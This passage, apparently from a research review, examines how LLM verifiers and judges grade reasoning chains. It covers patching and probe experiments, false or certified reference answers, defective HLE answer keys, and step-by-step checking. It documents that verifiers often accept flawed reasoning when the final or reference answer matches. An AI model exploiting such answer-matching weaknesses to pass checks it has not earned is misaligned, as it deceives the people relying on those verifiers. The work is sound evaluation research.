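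Patching every layer is almost the same as editing the text, because information about the answer reaches later tokens only through the answer's hidden states. The similar results for the three Qwen models are therefore expected and add little to the plain replacement result. The 14-point gap for GPT-oss-20B is harder to understand, and Sun and colleagues don't explain it.

Sun and colleagues got more evidence about where the information is by patching GPT-oss-20B one layer at a time. Patching early layers often flipped the verdict, since it is close to replacing the token. Patching deeper layers probably does less because later tokens have already picked up the original answer from the layers below. A flip at the chosen layer shows that the answer's hidden states still influence the verdict at that depth, but not that the experimenter has switched a judgment about the reasoning from "valid"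 to "invalid", even though a probe can predict validity well at that layer.

The saved states for 77 come from a chain in which 77 follows the line 96 − 20 = 76. The model may have already compared the two numbers in those states, in which case the patch carries over information about the mismatch as well as the number.

### What the linear probes measured

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on hidden states. If h is a hidden state, the probe learns weights w and a constant b and estimates

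P(reasoning valid) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Sun and colleagues took h from the last token of the solution, before the model began writing its assessment. They divided the chains into sound ones that the model accepted, flawed ones that it rejected, and flawed ones that it accepted. For GPT-oss-20B, a probe trained on chains from the first two groups, which the model had judged correctly, reached about 89% accuracy on other chains from those groups. Its accuracy fell below 50% on the flawed chains that the model had accepted.

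Sun and colleagues conclude that a valid answer can corrupt the model's representation of invalid reasoning. But every chain in all three groups ends in the correct answer, so the answer alone can't explain why the probe detects some flawed chains and misses others.

The probe may instead have learned to predict the model's verdict. In the probe's training data, the model accepted every sound chain and rejected every flawed one, so validity and verdict always matched. The probe did badly on flawed chains that the model went on to accept, as expected if it had learned the verdict.

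The kinds of flaw also differ between the groups. About 42% of the flawed chains that GPT-oss-20B rejected were circular, compared with about 4% of those it accepted, going by its detection rates. Roughly three quarters of the accepted chains had shuffled or missing steps. So the probe learned largely from pompous circular prose and was then tested on chains of ordinary, mostly correct lines. It might have failed on them whatever their final answers were.

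Sun and colleagues also trained a probe on all three groups. It remained close to chance on the accepted flawed chains, which they describe as linearly inseparable from valid reasoning. Their results for each type of flaw show that this description is too strong. A probe trained this way classified 84.0% of shuffled chains correctly, while GPT-oss-20B itself rejected only 22.8% of them. Even if the probe was right about every shuffled chain the model rejected, it must also have been right about at least 79% of the rest (61.2 of the remaining 77.2 percentage points), provided both figures cover the same chains. It classified only 56.9% of chains with a missing step correctly.

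The hidden states for shuffled chains do contain a usable sign of the disorder, but the model accepts the chains anyway. This fits the more charitable account, in which the grader detects the odd order but treats it as unimportant. Sun and colleagues prefer the reading that the correct answer overrides what the model has detected. The probe can't distinguish between these accounts because both predict the same hidden state at the end of the solution.

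#### Drift during grading

To follow the model as it graded, Sun and colleagues trained further probes at ten points in its written reasoning, from 10% of the way through to the end. The estimated probability that a chain was valid stayed near 1 for sound chains that the model accepted and near 0 for flawed chains that it rejected. For flawed chains that it accepted, the estimate began at about 0.5 and climbed above 0.8 just before the verdict. When they patched in the wrong answer at all layers, the estimate started higher but then fell towards the level for rejected chains.

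The climb could reflect the model's verdict as it forms, so it is weak evidence that the answer gradually outweighed the flaw. The probes' training data included chains where validity and verdict coincide, and by the later checkpoints the model has written down much of its opinion. Since the accepted flawed chains all end in acceptance by definition, a probe that tracked the forming verdict would have to climb for them. The starting value near 0.5 is more informative because it suggests that many of these verdicts were still open when the grading began.

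### The answer also clashes with the line above it

The patching results support the claim that the stated answer affects the verdict, because the verdicts changed while the reasoning stayed the same. Sun and colleagues go further and attribute the effect to an answer confirmation bias, in which the model works out the answer itself and then too readily accepts solutions that reach the same answer.

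Changing the answer to N + 1 is an ambiguous test because it creates two mismatches. In the shuffled pen chain "96 − 20 = 76; 12 × 8 = 96; 76", changing the answer to 77 makes it differ from both the correct solution and the result of the subtraction in the chain. A step checker that tolerates shuffled lines would accept the original and reject the edited version, because 77 doesn't follow from anything in the chain. Its verdict would flip every time without it solving the problem, and so would the verdict of a verifier that looked only for a mismatch at the end.

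Verifiers may even have instructions to look for this clash. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) prompts its verifier to catch "a final answer that contradicts the preceding work", but to reject a chain only for errors that change the answer. Under that policy, a verifier could find the false product in "98, 78, yes", accept the chain because the answer is still "yes", and reject "98, 78, no". Its verdicts would look like answer matching even though it had checked every step. Sun and colleagues avoid that ambiguity by prompting the model to fail any chain with a logical gap.

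Bertolazzi and colleagues show that some models do rely on the clash. They tested four small models, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, on one-line additions followed by a stated answer. A solution might say that 5 + 8 = 13 and then that Jane has 16 apples. Their errors fill the same four cells as these endings to the pen chain:

| Last two lines | Re-solver comparing answers | Verifier comparing the two lines | Step checker |
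|---|---|---|---|
| 96 − 20 = 76; 76 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| 96 − 20 = 76; 77 | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects, blames the answer |
| 96 − 20 = 77; 76 | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects, blames the subtraction |
| 96 − 20 = 77; 77 | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects, blames the subtraction |

Bertolazzi and colleagues counted a model as right only if it both rejected the solution with the error and accepted the matching solution without one.

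| Model | Wrong sum, correct answer | Correct sum, wrong answer | Same wrong number in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 59.0% | 12.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 98.5% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 86.4% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 89.5% | 89.4% | 41.0% |

This is close to the pattern expected from a model that compares the two lines. Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B caught nearly every error where the lines differed and almost none where they matched. All four models could always add the numbers correctly, so they could re-solve the problem but mostly did not use the result.

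Evidence from inside the models supports the same conclusion. Bertolazzi and colleagues identified "consistency heads", which are attention heads (components that let one token draw on others) that respond to whether the digits of the sum and the answer agree. In solutions with the same wrong number in both places, they replaced the activity of a few of these heads with activity from a solution where the numbers differed. The models then rejected many more of the wrong solutions. Overwriting randomly chosen heads served as a control. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the two numbers are compared in the middle layers, but a probe could read the correct sum only from the higher layers.

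These very small models gave a one-word verdict on single-digit sums. The models in Sun and colleagues' experiment write out their reasoning before they decide, so they could solve the problem and use the result. The clash is therefore a proven cause of flipped verdicts in the small models, but only a possible cause in Sun and colleagues' experiment.

#### Evidence for re-solving in the flipped verdicts

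One of Sun and colleagues' examples does look like re-solving. GPT-oss-20B accepted a circular solution to an algebra problem that ended in an expression beginning with 21a⁵. After patching changed the coefficient to 22, the model worked out the expression itself, got 21a⁵ instead, and rejected the solution without mentioning the circular reasoning.

Sun and colleagues classify this verdict as strict rejection, the category for graders that identify and penalize the flaw. This grader identified the altered coefficient. They report that strict rejections rose sharply after patching. If many of those rejections resemble this one, the rise doesn't mean the models became better at finding the original flaws. The share of graders that solved the problem independently stayed about the same.

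In another example, the correct answer to a question about a fundraiser was 9 hours. When the stated answer was changed to 10, GPT-oss-20B criticized the explanation as abstract, called the answer correct, and accepted the solution again. It can't have carefully compared the answer with a correct solution of its own.

The results by type of flaw seem to count against the idea that most flips happened because the changed answer contradicted a calculation. Circular chains contain little arithmetic to contradict, so under that explanation they should flip less often than the others. They flipped in 66.7% of cases for GPT-oss-20B and 44.4% for Qwen3-4B, and Sun and colleagues found no significant difference between types of flaw for any model they tested.

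However, the models had accepted very few circular chains, probably fewer than 20 for GPT-oss-20B and about 30 for Qwen3-4B. A test on so few cases would detect only a large difference. Circular chains also tend to state the answer before the last line. The fundraiser solution mentioned a 9-hour commitment, so changing the final answer to 10 created a contradiction that a verifier could spot without calculating anything.

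### Controls that would separate the explanations

The most direct control is to change the last step to match the altered answer. The experimenter changes the subtraction to 96 − 20 = 77 as well as changing the stated answer from 76 to 77. A verifier that rejected the chain because its last two lines disagreed should now accept it again, while one that compares the stated answer with its own should still reject it. Taşaltı and colleagues' results for solutions that repeat the wrong value throughout suggest that making the lines agree would matter for larger models too.

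A coherent alteration puts a new false step into the chain, so a verifier could also reject it by checking the subtraction. The experimenter can reduce this problem by placing the error earlier in the chain, for example at 12 × 8 = 97, and asking the verifier where the error is. A verifier that checks steps names the altered one, while one that re-solves the problem and compares only final answers can detect an error but has no particular reason to choose that step.

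Asking the verifier where the error is also helps with the simple N + 1 edit. If the edited chain also has a missing step, a strict step checker reports that gap, because it comes before the wrong answer. A verifier that names only the last line may have noticed that the line conflicts with the earlier steps, or it may have compared the answer with its own. Testing it on the coherent version can then distinguish these two cases.

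Another control keeps the mismatch between the reasoning and the stated answer, but makes the stated answer match the verifier's own. The experimenter finds problems that the verifier reliably gets wrong and ends each chain with the verifier's wrong answer. A verifier that relies on its own solution should be inclined to accept the chain, while one that compares neighbouring lines should reject it. This control requires harder problems than those in VAIR, because current models solve most of those easily.

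Flip rates for whole-number answers may overstate how readily the same verifier reacts to a wrong answer in words. In *C2-Faith* (2026), the altered steps that the model o4-mini caught tended to contain concrete mathematical content such as fractions and square roots, while those it wrongly accepted more often used procedural words such as "let" and "substitute". A number that is off by one, right after a calculation that gives the correct value, is a very concrete error. When "yes" is changed to "no" in the pen chain, the verifier has to work out that 76 is more than 70 to detect the contradiction.

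## Giving the verifier a true or a false reference answer

Changing the answer inside a chain also makes its last line contradict the line above it. An experimenter can avoid this by changing only the reference answer that the verifier receives with the chain. Any change in the verdict beyond random variation then comes from the reference.

Yeadon and colleagues did this with their physics solutions, after first measuring how much a true reference helps.

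### The chains and their labels

The problems come from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be hard for current models. Yeadon and colleagues kept text-only physics questions that need several steps of reasoning and have one exact answer. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote one numbered solution to each of 79 questions. Of the 237 chains, 130 were sound, 83 had wrong answers, and 24 were flawed but had correct answers.

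Each chain has one label for whether its final answer is correct and another for the first step that makes a false claim. Physicists labelled 174 of the chains. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 labelled all of them through a structured debate, and the lead author settled disagreements without seeing where each proposed label came from.

Among the chains that both the physicists and the models had labelled, they agreed on whether the answer was correct in 95.6% of cases and on whether there was an error in 79.3%. When both identified a step as wrong, they chose the same one only 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% for random choice. Human annotators in a pilot study agreed with one another on the exact step in only 43.4% of comparisons. Results about where errors occur are therefore less certain than results that depend only on the final answer.

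### Five ways to present the reference

Eight verifiers, ranging from Qwen3-32B to the much stronger Fable 5, reported whether each chain contained an error and, if so, which step was the first false one. A verifier "flags" a chain if it reports an error.

| Condition | What the verifier receives besides the problem and the chain |
|---|---|
| No reference | Nothing |
| Unverified reference | The correct answer, described as possibly right or wrong |
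| Certified reference | The correct answer, described as known to be correct |
| Late reference | Its own earlier verdict without a reference, then the certified answer and a chance to revise |
| Reconsideration control | Its own earlier verdict and a chance to revise, but no answer |

The control is there because models often change a verdict when simply asked to think again. The prompt for the certified reference also included a warning that a solution can reach the correct answer and still contain a false step.

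### What a true reference improved

Balanced accuracy, averaged over the eight verifiers, was 0.637 without a reference, 0.712 with an unverified one and 0.796 with a certified one. With a reference, the verifiers caught more of the flawed chains and accepted more of the sound ones, so it seems to have improved their judgement of both.

However, the conclusion-only oracle, which reads no steps, scores higher than the average for verifiers with a certified reference. It also beats the best verifier without one, Fable 5, which reached 0.844. The oracle catches 83 of the 107 flawed chains and accepts every sound one, which gives it the 0.888 calculated earlier. A high overall score on these chains is therefore poor evidence that a verifier with access to the answer has checked any steps.

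The verifiers were not simply following this rule, because they still flagged about a quarter of the sound chains when they had the certified answer. But separating the chains by type shows where most of the improvement came from. These acceptance rates are approximate and follow from the published averages:

| Chains | Accepted, no reference | Accepted, certified reference |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, correct answer | 66% | 76% |
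| Flawed, correct answer | 48% | 56% |
| Flawed, wrong answer | 35% | 5% |

The certified reference raised the flagging rate on chains with wrong answers by 29.9 percentage points. Without a reference, Qwen3-32B's balanced accuracy was barely above chance at 0.528, but with one it flagged 96.2% of these chains, almost as many as Fable 5 at 98.8%. A weak verifier can nearly match a strong one here because comparing two answers is much easier than checking a derivation.

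On the 24 flawed chains with correct answers, the share that the verifiers flagged fell by 8.3 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 19.6 points to a rise of 3.0, so the reference may not have made the verifiers worse at catching these errors. But a gain close to the 29.9-point gain on chains with wrong answers is very unlikely.

The chain effect barely changed, rising from about 18 points without a reference to about 20 with a certified one. This measure of the effect is rough because the sound and flawed chains are not matched pairs. The reference mostly made verifiers more likely to accept any chain with the correct answer, whether or not its reasoning was sound.

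The late reference shows the same pattern within individual chains. Among the chains they had accepted before seeing the answer, verifiers then flagged 93.8% of those with wrong answers, but only 18.0% of the flawed chains with correct answers. Compared with the reconsideration control, seeing the answer also raised the share of earlier flags that verifiers withdrew. The increase was 41.4 points on sound chains, where withdrawal was right, and 18.9 points on flawed chains with correct answers, where it was wrong.

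Stronger verifiers tended to be more selective about which flags they withdrew. Gemini 3.1 Pro was much more likely to withdraw a mistaken flag than a correct one, while Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B withdrew both at about the same rate.

### Finding the step

Localization improved less than detection. Verifiers named the labelled step in 26.1% of the flawed chains without a reference, 37.9% with a certified reference, and 41.8% with a late reference.

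A verifier that flags more chains will hit the right step more often by chance. Yeadon and colleagues corrected for this with a score that is 0 for random placement and 1 for perfect localization. The score rose from 0.199 without a reference to 0.306 with a certified one, so some of the improvement is real. Doubtful labels don't explain the improvement either, since localization also rose from 38.2% to 63.2% on 19 chains where the physicists and the models all picked the step given in the final label.

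A true reference answer can therefore help a verifier check the reasoning. If the pen problem asked for a number and the verifier knew the answer was 76, it could work backwards and see that the total before the subtraction must have been 96.

But many of the extra flags marked the wrong step. The share of flawed chains in which the verifier located no error fell from 38.3% to 16.5%, while the share in which it named a step after the true first error rose from 20.9% to 34.7%. Verifiers may have worked backwards from the wrong answer and stopped at a consequence of the error before reaching its source. The study doesn't test this explanation.

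### What was wrong with the 24 chains

Yeadon and colleagues sorted the 24 flawed chains with correct answers by the role of the error, which undermines the argument in only two of them:

| Role of the error | Chains | Flagged, no reference | Flagged, certified reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired later, or part of an exploratory attempt | 8 | 45.3% | 35.9% |
| In a side claim that the answer doesn't need | 7 | 44.6% | 37.5% |
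| In the calculation, but without effect on the answer | 7 | 57.1% | 55.4% |
| Undermines the argument | 2 | 87.5% | 56.2% |

One of the two serious cases concerns a violin with a mute on its bridge. The question asks which parameter changes and whether it goes up or down. The model answered "down" because the amplitude decreases. The correct parameter was a frequency, which also goes down because the mute adds mass, so the model's answer was right for the wrong reason.

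The other question asks how many values in a set lie below 14. The model wrongly treated two of the values as identical. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, so both are below 14 and the total was still right. The pen chain with 98 in it works in much the same way.

The milder errors are more debatable. In one chain, the model claims a quantity equals 1, then several steps later calculates its true value and uses that instead. The labelling rules count the first claim as an error, but a verifier that accepted the chain might reasonably have treated that claim as a discarded idea. Exploratory reasoning also caused the most disagreement among annotators in the pilot.

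So the low flagging rates on these chains partly reflect a strict standard. The standard is less likely to explain why the certified reference didn't help, because the share flagged fell in all four groups. But the groups are small, and the share fell by less than two points in the third. The author also had to decide the labels for 16 of the 24 chains, and everyone who produced the labels could see the reference answer, which may have made subtle errors easier to miss.

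### A false reference with the chain untouched

The comparison between wrong-answer and correct-answer chains involves different mistakes in different problems. To isolate the effect of the reference, Yeadon and colleagues kept the prompt for the certified reference and replaced only the answer in it. With the pen chains, the four versions would be:

| Chain | Certified reference | Step checker | Verifier that compares the answer with the reference |
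|---|---|---|---|
| 86, 66, no | Yes (true) | Rejects | Rejects |
| 86, 66, no | No (false) | Rejects | Accepts |
| 96, 76, yes | Yes (true) | Accepts | Accepts |
| 96, 76, yes | No (false) | Accepts | Rejects |

For 82 flawed chains with wrong answers, the false reference was the chain's own answer. For 50 sound chains, it was a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. Yeadon and colleagues tested seven of the eight verifiers, leaving out Kimi K3 because they couldn't turn off random sampling in its output.

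Verifiers flagged 65.9 percentage points fewer of the flawed chains when the false reference agreed with the wrong conclusion than when they had the true reference. They also flagged 38.9 points fewer than with no reference, so losing the true reference's help explains only part of the drop. When the false reference contradicted sound chains, verifiers flagged 58.0 points more of them. A perfect step checker would show no change in any of these comparisons, while a verifier that only compared the answer with the reference would change by 100 points between a true reference and a false one.

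The false reference also led verifiers to accept chains whose errors they had found without a reference. In 177 cases, a verifier with no reference had correctly named the step containing the error. When given the true reference, verifiers accepted the chain in 2 of these cases. When given the false reference that agreed with the chain, they accepted it in 98 (55.4%). Because the verifiers had already found these errors, lack of skill doesn't explain the acceptances.

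Of the 199 new flags on sound chains, 165 (82.9%) were on a step before the conclusion. This result depends on those chains being correctly labeled as error-free.

### Strong verifiers were affected too

The table lists the seven verifiers by their balanced accuracy without a reference. All changes are in percentage points.

| Verifier | Balanced accuracy, no reference | Flawed chains: false against true reference | Flawed chains: false against no reference | Sound chains: false against true reference |
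|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.844 | −78.7 | −64.1 | +65.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.795 | −72.0 | −57.3 | +63.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.632 | −79.3 | −26.8 | +72.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.595 | −81.5 | −58.5 | +66.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.540 | −74.4 | −24.4 | +72.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.528 | −56.1 | −23.2 | +45.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.525 | −19.5 | −18.3 | +20.8 |

Fable 5 flagged 83.3% of the flawed chains when it had no reference answer, but 19.2% when it was given a false reference that agreed with the chain. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 84.1% to 26.8%. With the false reference, both models did worse than any of the other five verifiers did without a reference.

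Strong verifiers had large drops in the fourth column partly because they had more correct flags to lose, but they also lost a large share of those flags. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell by about two thirds, as did Qwen-2.5-72B's, and Fable 5's fell by about three quarters. Fable 5 ran out of its output budget on some chains and gave usable pairs of verdicts on only 38 of the 50 sound ones, but leaving Fable 5 out barely changes the averages.

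DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdicts changed least because it flagged almost every chain regardless of the reference, so this isn't evidence of careful checking. None of the seven verifiers combined good accuracy with verdicts that stayed the same when the reference changed.

Even a verifier that did so wouldn't necessarily be checking steps, because it might ignore the reference and re-solve the problem. Fable 5's results without a reference are consistent with this. It flagged 83.3% of the flawed chains with wrong answers, but its published rates imply that it flagged only between 7 and 12 of the 24 flawed chains with correct answers. The errors in those 24 chains are also milder, which could explain the difference even if Fable 5 didn't re-solve the problems.

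### Is it a mistake to trust the reference?

One could object that the verifiers' behavior was sensible. The prompt described the reference as known to be correct, and a correct answer is evidence of sound reasoning. In this collection, 45% of all chains are flawed, compared with 16% of those with correct answers. Even when a step looks wrong, a verifier should therefore rate an error as less likely if the answer is known to be right.

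Yeadon and colleagues largely accept this. They say that relying on the reference is not necessarily irrational if the reference is reliable. They object to it in evaluation, because a verifier's score then combines its own checking of the derivation with outside information about the conclusion. This objection seems right, since someone who wants to catch bad reasoning behind acceptable answers needs to know how well the verifier checks reasoning, and even sensible use of the answer key can hide that.

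The objection is also stronger for some verifiers than for others. If a verifier often flags sound chains, it is reasonable for it to drop a flag when told that the answer is correct. Fable 5 rarely flagged sound chains. Without a reference, it flagged only about 5 of them, so even the low estimate of 7 correct flags among the 24 means that most of its flags on correct-answer chains were right. Given that record, it should on average have kept a flag when told that the answer was correct. But a verifier has no access to its own record, and it may have been less confident about the errors it found in the wrong-answer chains.

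The difficulty of the physics may also justify deferring to the reference answer. If a verifier judges that step 5 uses the wrong formula, but a trusted source confirms the answer that step 5 leads to, the verifier may reasonably conclude that it has misunderstood the physics. The same reasoning would not justify accepting 12 × 8 = 98, which is false whatever the reference answer is. Repeating the experiment with simple arithmetic errors would show whether verifiers defer even when they have no reason to doubt their own judgement.

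Even the flags on interior steps of sound chains are partly understandable. A wrong answer suggests an error somewhere in the chain, and most steps come before the conclusion. The prompt also required a step number and a sentence naming the specific error, so a verifier that judged the answer wrong could have flagged an interior step simply because the error was more likely to be there. But a developer who used that verdict to correct or train a model would still be penalizing a valid step.

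### False solutions in physics marking

An earlier study, *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026), found similar deference in marking. Five models marked GPT-3.5's answers to 1,151 physics questions from British school exams and university textbooks. They marked each answer with no solution, with the correct solution, and with a false solution. DeepSeek-V3.2 made the false solutions by altering the correct ones, for example by flipping a sign or changing the result by a factor of ten.

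The table gives the average difference between the model's mark and the human mark, as a fraction of the marks available. Individual human markers differed from the majority verdict by 0.051.

| Marker | No solution | Correct solution | False solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.131 | 0.083 | 0.381 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 0.065 | 0.249 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.092 | 0.070 | 0.216 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.185 | 0.112 | 0.369 |
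| Grok 4.1 | 0.112 | 0.101 | 0.384 |

Every model was less accurate with the false solution than with no solution. On five multi-step questions, all five models gave zero to an answer that the human markers had judged fully correct.

Some of this happened because the models were following the prompt, which told them to mark by comparing the student's response with the supplied solution, although it also told them to give credit for a clearly correct alternative method. Most of the questions were worth only one or two marks, so the study is better evidence about marking answers than about checking long derivations.

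Even when given false solutions, however, the models tended to rank better answers above worse ones, so they didn't ignore the students' work. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rank correlation with human marks fell from 0.885 with correct solutions to 0.719 with false ones.

More reasoning gave mixed results. Asking DeepSeek-V3.2 to think step by step reduced its error with false solutions from 0.369 to 0.253, still far above its error of 0.108 with the same prompt and no solution. DeepSeek-Reasoner, which reasons at length before it answers, had an error of 0.391 with false solutions, slightly worse than the original 0.369. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues suggest that it may have used its extra reasoning to compare the response with the false solution.

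### When judges ignore the reference

Models don't always follow the reference they are given. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced the reference answers to factual questions with wrong ones and told judges to grade by the reference, so following the false reference was correct. GPT-4o's accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the replacement was a random answer of the same type, because it often rejected answers that matched the reference. GPT-5's accuracy fell by only 2.3 points.

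The judges relied on their own answers to the questions. Lee and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy when the replacement matched a judge's own wrong answer. Plausible replacements also reduced most judges' accuracy less than random ones did. On the science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 77.1% with plausible replacements and to 49.8% with random ones.

This may explain why the physics verifiers deferred so readily. The problems were hard, so the verifiers probably had no firm answer of their own, and the false references were plausible because each was an answer a model had actually given. On easier problems, a verifier might rely more on its own answer and less on the reference. It would then look more independent in this test, even if it still checked no steps.

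### Wrong answer keys

False references also occur without anyone planting them. Of the 99 HLE physics questions that Yeadon and colleagues examined closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or made no physical sense. They corrected the reference answers for 14 of the 79 questions they used. Without those corrections, 42 of the 237 chains would have had a defective reference.

Errors in the answer key would also make a rule that only compares answers less accurate. If those errors were spread evenly over the chains and never matched a chain's wrong answer, the rule would reject about 18% of the sound chains, and its balanced accuracy would fall from 0.888 to about 0.82. It would also flag about four of the 24 flawed chains with correct answers, but only because the key was wrong.

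*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found even more problems in HLE. Of the 202 text-only physics questions, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 98 on every attempt. Physicists reviewed those 98 and judged that 86 were defective or had a wrong reference answer. That is 43% of the 202, not counting any defects in the 104 questions that nobody reviewed.

The estimate from Ansari and colleagues includes ambiguous questions and missing assumptions as well as wrong answers, while the estimate of 16 out of 99 includes only defective reference answers. Their labels are uncertain. Two reviewers examined 84 of the 98 questions and disagreed on 24. In 13 of those, one reviewer blamed the question or answer key and the other blamed the model. All the reviewers also saw a preliminary review written by AI, which may have influenced them.

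Another audit, *HLE-Verified* (2026), reports relatively few defects in physics. But this is a count, and physics makes up less than a tenth of HLE, so the defect rate in physics could still be high.

Some of the errors are easy to confirm. One question asks for the ratio (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where each θ is the angle an observer sees between two stars. The reference answer of −√2 must be wrong, because a cosine is never greater than 1 and so neither the numerator nor the denominator can be negative. The reviewer traced the mistake to the last line of arithmetic and gave the correct value as 2 − √2, which was also GPT-5.6 Sol's answer.

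## Withholding the conclusion, the later steps or the question

An experimenter can prevent a verifier from matching answers by removing the answer instead of falsifying it. The experimenter can also remove the later steps or the question. Each removal blocks a different way of reaching a verdict. The table uses the flawed chain for the pen problem, which asks whether a shop that has 12 boxes of 8 pens and removes 20 pens has more than 70 left.

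| Withheld | What the verifier still sees | Closed | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated answer | The question; 12 × 8 = 98; 98 − 20 = 78 | Comparing the stated answer with another | Step checking; re-solving; working out the missing answer from the last line |
| Steps after the current one | The question; 12 × 8 = 98 | Comparing final answers; noticing an error by its consequences | Step checking; re-solving and comparing intermediate figures |
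| Question | 12 × 8 = 98; 98 − 20 = 78; yes | Re-solving, unless the chain gives the question away | Checking the steps against each other, but not against the question |

### Hiding the stated answer

Deleting the last line of a chain does not fully hide its answer. Without its "yes", the flawed pen chain still ends in 98 − 20 = 78, and a verifier that knows the question can infer the "yes" because 78 is more than 70. It can then compare that "yes" with its own answer and accept the chain, as it would have before. Deleting the subtraction too leaves 12 × 8 = 98, which a verifier that re-solves the problem can still compare with its own 96.

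*Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) reports that off-the-shelf reasoning models told to verify a solution sometimes tried to solve the problem from scratch and never gave a verdict in the required form.

Masking the answer throughout the chain helps a little. *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025) prompts a language model to mask every part of the reasoning that matches the answer or means the same thing, except where the reasoning only restates the question. If the pen question asked for the number of pens left, this would mask 76 wherever it appeared in the sound chain. But the chain would still contain 96 − 20, so the verifier could calculate the answer.

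A masking experiment would still be informative if the verdicts changed. Suppose a verifier accepts 60% of flawed chains when their correct answers are visible and 40% of the same chains when the answers are masked (invented figures). Seeing the correct answers probably led it to accept some of the flawed chains. The experimenter would also have to mask the answers of sound chains, in case the verifier is more likely to reject any chain that stops early. If the verdicts didn't change, the result would be hard to interpret, because the verifier might have worked out the missing answers.

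A limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that hides only the stated answer from an LLM judge or PRM and compares its verdicts on the same chains with and without it. The experiment would take almost no extra work for a PRM that reads from left to right. The earlier scores can't depend on an answer that comes later, so the experimenter can just ignore the score for the last step. Hiding the answer could matter for the PRMs that Zhang and colleagues found often give their lowest score to the final step. If the lowest step score decides the verdict, hiding the final step would raise the score of every solution where that step scored lowest.

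The opposite test keeps the answer and removes reasoning. When Taşaltı and colleagues deleted the last quarter of each chain and put the final answer back, acceptance by their three judges fell by 8, 6 and 3 percentage points. Changing only the final answer lowered it by 75, 64 and 20 points. The deletion also leaves a noticeable break in the text, so even the smaller falls may overstate the effect of the missing reasoning. Accepting the shortened chains may be reasonable, however, because a reasoning model may reach its answer well before the last quarter of a long chain and use the rest to recheck it.

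*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) goes further and withholds the whole chain. Its judge rules on a question q and an answer a, first alone and then with the reasoning r, and the difference measures the effect of the reasoning:

ΔJ = J(q, a, r) − J(q, a)

If ΔJ is always zero, the judge ignores the chain. If it isn't, the judge may have checked the chain or only found it persuasive. Taşaltı and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Tu and others that weaker judges more readily accept wrong answers that come with a fluent chain.

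### Judging one step at a time

A stricter way to withhold the answer is to hide everything after the step under review. Yeadon and colleagues added this condition to their physics study. The verifier judged each step separately. For step k, it received the problem and the chain up to that step, with instructions to assume that the earlier steps had already been checked and to decide whether step k introduced the first error. A chain counted as flagged if the verifier flagged any of its steps, and the earliest flagged step counted as the verifier's location for the error.

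| Average over verifiers | Whole chain | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.637 | 0.614 |
| First error located exactly | 26.1% | 19.6% |
| Flawed chains missed | 38.3% | 42.2% |

Yeadon and colleagues report that, without a reference answer, verifiers' accuracy was 0.614 when they checked step by step without seeing the conclusion and 0.637 when they saw the chain's own conclusion. Accuracy rose to 0.796 when they also had an answer certified as correct. This order is consistent with verifiers relying on the conclusion. But the step-by-step condition changes several things at once, as they acknowledge, so the difference between 0.637 and 0.614 doesn't isolate the effect of the missing conclusion.

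Hiding the later steps removes useful context as well as the answer. An early mistake in a physics derivation may look plausible until it produces an absurd value several steps later. A verifier that reads the whole chain can notice the absurd value and reject the chain, even if it never finds the original mistake. In the whole-chain condition, the verifier flagged about a fifth of the flawed chains at a later step like this, and these flags still counted as catches.

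The step-by-step instructions discourage the verifier from catching an earlier error at a later step. Suppose it wrongly accepts 12 × 8 = 98. It must then judge 98 − 20 = 78 assuming that 98 is right. Under that assumption the step is correct, so the verifier loses its second chance to catch the error. In Balcan and colleagues' formal version of prefix checking, the verifier sees only prefixes whose earlier steps are correct. Yeadon and colleagues' verifiers had to assume that the earlier steps were correct without this guarantee.

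### How false alarms accumulate

Judging steps separately also gives a verifier many chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags each sound step with probability f, and its mistakes on different steps are independent, the chance that it wrongly flags a sound chain of n steps is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a verifier wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, the chance that it flags at least one step in a sound ten-step chain is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. For twenty steps, the chance is 64%. To keep the rate for a ten-step chain down to 5%, the verifier could wrongly flag only about one sound step in 200. Real mistakes probably cluster, because a verifier that wrongly flags some notation may do so each time it appears, and this would make the rate for the whole chain lower than the formula predicts.

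False alarms also affect the results on flawed chains. If the first error is at step 6, the same verifier has a 23% chance of flagging one of the five sound steps before it. Such a flag would count as catching the flawed chain but putting the error in the wrong place. Accumulated false alarms can therefore raise the detection rate while lowering the localization rate.

When they judged the physics study's chains step by step, Fable 5 accepted 96.7% of the sound ones and DeepSeek-V4-Flash accepted 17.8%. If a chain has ten steps and mistakes are independent, this means Fable 5 wrongly flags about 0.3% of sound steps and DeepSeek-V4-Flash about 16%. Yeadon and colleagues say that a verifier like DeepSeek-V4-Flash couldn't be a selective check on a running process because it would interrupt most of the sound ones.

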